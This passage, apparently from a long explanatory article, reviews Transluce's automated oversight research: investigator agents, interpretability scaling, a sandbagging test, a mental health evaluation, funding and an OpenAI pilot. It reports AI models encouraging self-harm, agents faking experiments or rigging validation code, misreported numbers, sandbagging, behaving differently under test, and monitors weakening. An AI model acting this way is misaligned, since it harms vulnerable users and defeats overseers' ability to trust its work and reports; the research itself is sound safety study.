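where E is the average over the subject model's *own* responses. It holds because an average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. In the simplest case, *S* is zero for a response that shows the behaviour and hugely negative for any other. Then exp(λ*S*) is either 1 or practically 0, and the right-hand side is just the logarithm of the probability that the subject model shows the behaviour.

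Suppose, using invented numbers, that only two responses count as harmful. The subject model gives the first with probability 0.00006 and the second with probability 0.00004, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The helper gives each half the time.

- The first response earns log(0.00006 / 0.5), or −9.03.
- The second earns log(0.00004 / 0.5), or −9.43.
- The average is −9.23, which corresponds to a probability of 0.000098.

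This is just under the true value of 0.0001, as it should be. If the investigator finds a prompt that makes both harmful responses ten times as likely, the average reward rises to −6.93. The investigator can therefore learn from small improvements, even though neither prompt would usually produce a harmful response in 100 tries.

However, a low reward isn't evidence that a prompt is safe, because the helper may be writing harmful responses that the subject model would never give and missing the ones it would. The method also needs the probability that the subject model assigns to a given text, which is available for open models but often not for proprietary ones.

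*3b1b Talent*, a recruitment page from the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, summarises the results. Transluce trained investigators against open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, and required the prompts to be realistic. The investigators found previously unknown behaviours, including encouragement of self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

Because the prompts are ordinary, a developer can't dismiss the result as the product of a strange jailbreak. But the result doesn't measure how often real users would see such a response, since the investigator was searching for prompts that produce it.

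Transluce has since applied automated elicitation much more widely. Its *WeirdChat* (2026) catalogues over 1,300 patterns of behaviour in leading open models, from making up a user's name to encouraging self-harm. The lab says such behaviours have become harder to find as models have improved.

### Do the results improve with scale?

As the explainer makes more attempts to describe a neuron, the average score of its best description rises, roughly following a power law. The fit is close enough that Choi and colleagues could use results for up to 25 attempts to predict those for up to 50. But the gains shrink quickly, and the score has a ceiling. Training the explainer on its own best descriptions raised the ceiling, and 50 attempts then did as well as about 150 had before. A second round of training helped much less.

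Huang and colleagues trained Predictive Concept Decoders on 18, 36, 72 and 144 million tokens. More data generally improved the decoders' answers about jailbreaks and secret hints, and on the hardest jailbreak the version with the bottleneck began to succeed only at around 72 million tokens. The concepts also became easier to interpret, but this improvement levelled off somewhere between 72 and 144 million tokens.

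Sparse autoencoders, the older method for finding readable concepts, didn't level off in the same way. With 50 active concepts per token, they overtook the new encoder once training passed 36 million tokens. To find out why, the team built hybrids of the two methods. The hybrids trained to predict outputs also levelled off, which suggests that the training objective is the cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that this objective may be too easy, so the encoder eventually learns little more from it. Training the same way with more computing power would probably not fix that.

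Transluce's *Research* page lists three later reports on scale, each about a different task:

- *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models* (August 2026) concerns models that answer questions about another model's activations, as the decoder does. A trillion parameters is over 100 times the size of the Llama model in the decoder experiments.
- *Scaling Laws for Exact String Elicitation* (August 2026) concerns finding a prompt that makes a model produce a particular piece of text, word for word.
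- *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction* (November 2026) concerns predicting how further training will change a model.

Researchers can check the results of all three tasks, which makes the tasks good for training. It is less clear whether success at them amounts to understanding. Huang and colleagues argue that when an assistant succeeds at such a task, "its competence implies understanding", because it must have learned something true about the subject model.

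That seems right, but what the assistant has learned may be of little use to a person. An investigator could become excellent at finding prompts that produce exact strings, even if nobody can explain why those prompts work. Predicting the effects of training is closer to what people usually mean by understanding, because a developer could learn of a bad side effect in advance. Even then, an accurate forecast might come without an explanation. The decoder's bottleneck is meant to address this, although Huang and colleagues concede that it makes concepts legible to the decoder, which is only a "(very rough) proxy for the human".

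### A plan to turn questions into programs

In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes training one large model on a great many experiments of this kind. A user would ask it a question in ordinary language, and it would turn the question into a Python program that tests the subject model. It would then suggest cases that pass the test, which the user could check by running the program.

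His main example is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it could. The program takes a description of a type of task, such as moderately difficult coding problems, and does the following:

1. It asks a language model to write 20 tasks of that type.
2. It gives each task to the subject model twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another model rates the technical skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
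4. The program subtracts the average for the labelled tasks from the average for the unlabelled ones, and reports whether the gap is greater than 1.5.

If the averages were 8.1 without the label and 6.2 with it, the gap would be 1.9 and the program would report sandbagging. The hard part is finding a type of task that produces such a gap. Steinhardt would train the oversight model to work backwards from "the gap is greater than 1.5" to a description of tasks that makes it true. More generally, the model would learn to predict any of a program's outputs from the others. He hopes this training can do for oversight what predicting the next word did for language models.

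Steinhardt writes that the training data "can never be 'wrong'" because running a program determines its outputs. This is true of the outputs, but a program can still measure the wrong thing. The label might make a model more cautious and its replies less impressive, without the model deliberately underperforming. A model that recognises evaluations without being told might sandbag in both conditions, so the gap would be close to zero. If the oversight model tries thousands of task descriptions, some will pass 1.5 by chance, so anyone using the program should repeat the test on fresh tasks.

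A person can at least read the program and object to it, which is harder with a model's opaque verdict. The plan has stages, which Steinhardt compares to the progression from GPT-1 to GPT-4, so that the team can tell early whether it is working. The team intends to draw on existing research papers to get enough varied programs.

The plan depends on Steinhardt's working thesis that any well-defined question about oversight can take this form. He supports it with worked examples. Sandbagging is a relatively easy example because the program can switch the evaluation label on and off. He also wants the assistant to say whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, but it's much less clear what the program should compare to answer that.

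## What would this do for AI safety, and can the results be trusted?

Overseeing an AI model has usually meant checking that its answers match human judgements or that it completes tasks correctly. In her FAR.AI talk of November 2025, Schwettmann argued that these checks are not enough, because a deployed model becomes part of a larger system of users and software. Even if the model matched human preferences perfectly, somebody would have to keep measuring how that system behaves.

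Richard Cook's principle applies here. Overseers need to know how close a system is to failing and which changes push it closer. They can then use what they learn to adjust other parts of the system, including the reward signals that train the model.

### From a vague worry to a number

Schwettmann's talk goes through the measurement roughly as follows:

1. Define the behaviour. This is harder than it sounds, because people disagree about what counts as, say, sycophancy. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts of AI agents, takes an informal description and produces a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present in a transcript. Human experts can then criticise the rubric.
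2. Find the situations that produce it. Investigator agents do the searching, and the rubric supplies their reward. In one of Schwettmann's examples, an investigator wrote as an anxious and depressed user, and the open model Qwen advised that user to injure themselves as a reminder that they were still alive.
3. Vary the situations. Researchers change features of the input in a controlled way to see how each one affects the response. Schwettmann called this work preliminary.
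4. Estimate how often those situations come up in real use. Anyone with access to real conversations can measure the behaviour directly. Transluce has also been building simulated users, which allow comparisons between models.

The fourth step can change the conclusion. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 20% of conversations of a certain kind. If the model has 100 million conversations a day and one in a million is of that kind, it gives dangerous advice 20 times a day. If one in a thousand is of that kind, it does so 20,000 times a day.

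### The mental health evaluation

In August 2026 Transluce published an evaluation of how AI models respond to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The evaluation used over 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

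Newer models did much better than older ones. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often steered users towards human support. The newest models reinforced delusions and mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce could reach the older models only through their developer interfaces, so those models may have behaved differently for people who used them in an app.

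The remaining problems tended to arise when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves, and a few helped write farewell notes. Fried and Mills reported in *AI safety gaps* (Axios, 2026) that the same reply could contain both help and harm. A model might urge someone to seek support and then supply the material they had asked for. A test that only checked whether the reply mentioned a crisis hotline would miss the harm.

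Schwettmann told Axios that "there are always going to be failures", and that the solution is to anticipate them rather than build a perfect model. The evaluation illustrates her point, since a developer can act on a finding as specific as the one about farewell notes.

It gives less evidence of how often things go wrong in real life. Transluce designed many of the simulated users as difficult edge cases, so a figure like 36% isn't a forecast for ordinary users, even those in crisis. OpenAI and Anthropic did provide anonymised information about real mental health conversations, which Transluce used to make its simulations more realistic.

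The sample is also small for rare behaviours. With about 650 conversations per variant, a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 such conversations would have about an even chance of not appearing for a given variant.

### Who should do the judging?

When they launched Transluce, Schwettmann and Steinhardt argued that AI companies can't be the main judges of their own safety, because commercial priorities give them a conflict of interest. They wanted AI auditing tools to be open so that outsiders could use and criticise them. Transluce planned to start by analysing open models in public. Once people had vetted its methods, it would work with companies and governments to bring internal assessments up to the same standard.

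The mental health evaluation follows this fairly closely. Transluce released the transcripts, the simulated users' profiles, the rubrics and more than a million judging results. A developer could use this material to train a model to do well with those 157 simulated users without making it much safer for anyone else. Regularly creating new simulated users would help, though it would make scores harder to compare over time.

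Transluce's independence from AI developers is a matter of degree. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, 32% of its revenue in 2025 came from employees of Anthropic and 6% from employees of OpenAI, all as unrestricted personal donations. It received nothing directly from AI developers, and as of November 2026 it had carried out no paid evaluations, though the policy would allow them if disclosed. Transluce accepts no funding that gives a funder editorial control, and it bars staff with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems.

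These are sensible protections, but a lab can worry about losing donations even if no donor asks for anything. More than a third of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from people at two companies whose models it evaluates. Publishing the figures lets readers take this conflict into account, but doesn't remove it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, describes a six-week pilot inside OpenAI that will further test the founders' position. From early December, Transluce staff will work on site and assess how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task). They will see the raw reasoning text of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

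OpenAI keeps considerable control:

- It approves the staff members who take part.
- It decides whether they get any further access they ask for.
- It can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models.

Transluce otherwise retains editorial control over its report. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI declined, and it can say publicly if the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

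The pilot seems worthwhile because it shows outsiders evidence they would otherwise never see. But it falls well short of the openness the founders called for, particularly for internal-only models. If one of those has a serious problem, Transluce will tell the committee but not the public.

### Can one opaque model explain another?

Using AI to explain AI may only shift the problem of trust to the explainer, which is also a neural network. It could make mistakes that nobody notices, or deliberately mislead people, perhaps to protect a subject model that shares its aims. Deliberate deception is harder to dismiss when the two models are closely related, as with the decoder that Transluce adapted from a copy of the model it explains.

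To see whether explainers can be trusted, Schwettmann and her MIT colleagues test them on problems with known answers, as they did in FIND. Steinhardt proposes having the explainer produce programs that a person can read and run. In the mental health evaluation, Transluce checked its simulated users and automated judges with human labelling, automated diagnostics and anonymised data about real use.

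All of these work better against mistakes than against deceit. A deceptive explainer could protect its subject by answering the test questions correctly and giving false answers only where nobody knows the truth. Programs leave less room for this because anyone can rerun them. But Steinhardt's sandbagging example uses a model to rate the replies, and that model could also be wrong or biased. Using judges from several developers would make a shared bias less likely, though models with similar training data may still make similar mistakes.

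Chenhao Tan, the speaker in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggested that the field would make a good testbed for studying sandbagging and research sabotage. A team could instruct an agent to sabotage an investigation and see whether the reviewers notice.

### Experiments that never happened

Tan was mainly concerned with reviewing and trusting agents' work, which he said had replaced getting them to run experiments as the bottleneck by 2025. Besides the agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when they hadn't, he described one that had to validate its findings about a model's internal components. Its code only checked whether each component was on the list the agent had started with, so every component was bound to pass.

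His team's answer is another agent, MechEvalAgent, which checks whether the code carries out the stated plan, whether another agent can reproduce the findings, and whether the findings hold in new situations. The last check is the most informative and the most difficult, since human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. Tan acknowledged that his team doesn't know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself.

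Newer models have the same failing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the LessWrong user peralice describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that tempt a model to cheat. Some runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating looked so honest that peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader. But the numbers Fable reported using in its solutions differed slightly from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered.

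Transluce's reply is to make the agent's work visible before and after it runs. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026), signed by "The Docent Team" and not by Schwettmann individually, describes how this works in Docent:

1. A user asks a coding agent a question about a set of transcripts.
2. The agent writes a short Python script. Its query steps select and organise the data, and its reading steps ask a language model to judge it.
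3. Docent doesn't carry out the reading steps immediately. It displays them as a plan, with the full prompt for each, and waits for the user's approval.
4. The results appear in a table. The language model's claims come with citations to particular places in the transcripts.

In the team's demonstration, a coding agent selected 200 successful runs from SWE-rebench, a software engineering test, and had GPT-5.5 rate each from 1 to 10 for signs of cheating. The team found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

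This is a good answer to part of the problem. Docent links each result to the computation that produced it, so an agent can't easily pretend to have read something it didn't. But analysis plans only cover the study of transcripts and other stored data. If an agent claims to have disabled part of a network, somebody still has to check the code for that experiment.

The citations also help more with false alarms than with missed cases. A user can click on a suspicious run and see whether it involved cheating, but has no reason to check a run that GPT-5.5 wrongly rated as innocent. Reading a random sample of the innocent-looking runs would give some idea of how many it missed. Users can also tell their agent to approve plans automatically, which saves time but skips the human review that the system is meant for.

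### How much understanding would be enough?

If Anyone Builds It praises Transluce highly but is bleak about what its work achieves overall. Co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls applauding hard after the lab's demonstration with 9.9 and 9.11, because he had never before seen anyone find an influence inside a language model's reasoning and remove it to correct a mistake. He also notes that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line Python program. And knowing roughly what millions of activations relate to is different from fully knowing what a single one means.

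According to a guess on the page, interpretability has come between 0.02% and 2% of the way to being able to handle AI's main problems. The page also expresses doubt that the field can catch up "at the current pace", because each generation of models is so much more complex than the last.

Schwettmann's talk doesn't address the book, but a possible reply from her wider argument is that automation is meant to change the current pace. The page itself estimates that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable, so slow progress might partly reflect a lack of effort. It's uncertain how much automation would speed up progress, though, because some of Transluce's own results level off with more training.

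Her emphasis on measurement also makes safety work less dependent on understanding a model's internals. Nobody had to explain any neurons to discover that chatbots were helping with farewell notes. This partly answers Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who argued in AI Frontiers in 2025 that the search for mechanisms inside models is misguided. If they're right, Monitor and the neuron descriptions are much less useful for safety, but the mental health evaluation is still as useful as before.

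The reply works less well for the dangers Yudkowsky has in mind. He is concerned with AI that can devise strategies its creators never considered. A rubric describes a behaviour somebody has already thought of, so even good measurements of known failures could miss the worst ones.

### Models that suspect a test

A more immediate problem with testing from the outside is that a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news article about research by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

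AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) is mainly about monitors, which are often AI models. They review the actions and written reasoning of AI agents in use to try to stop them before they cause harm. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This complicates Schwettmann's proposal, because continuous measurement of deployed systems would rely on much the same evidence.

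But suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for made a large difference, and the direction depended on whether the stated purpose was correct.

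Peralice got a different result with Fable 5.2. On one task, the model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). Peralice calls the work very tentative. It may not conflict with the OpenAI study, because the added line also hints at what the test is for.

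Developers don't always report how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators using tools that read the model's internal state linked this awareness to a concrete choice it made in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how to correct the results.

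Most of the direct replies come from people other than Schwettmann. One is to make tests more realistic, as Anthropic has done with Petri, its tool for automated audits. Petri's auditor has to invent instructions, tools and code for each scenario, and a capable model can spot signs that they are fake. Realism is also hard to measure. Anthropic points out that counting how often a model mentions being tested misses any suspicion it doesn't state, and that a model asked afterwards whether a scenario was realistic may not judge this well.

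Another reply is to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model thinks the situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, which studied an incident in which the model tried to attack real people during an AISI test and found that it often reasons that its targets are simulated. This reply works only for alarming results. A model that helps with a farewell note in a simulation has shown that it will do so, but one that refuses may only have recognised the test.

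Schwettmann's own work points to two further options. The first is to measure behaviour in real conversations where possible, which she suggested in her talk for a different reason. Real conversations contain no artificial scenario for a model to detect, although it may still misclassify them as artificial.

The second is to look inside the model. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, another FAR.AI talk, describes an experiment that altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet. In some conditions the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if suspicion of being tested had been holding it back, though the speaker said questions about causality remained. When Schwettmann and Steinhardt launched Transluce, they similarly wanted users to be able to search for cases where a model's internal features relate to deception but its output shows no sign of it.

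Both options need access that outside evaluators seldom have. The OpenAI pilot will provide some of it, including transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention access to real users' conversations or the models' activations.
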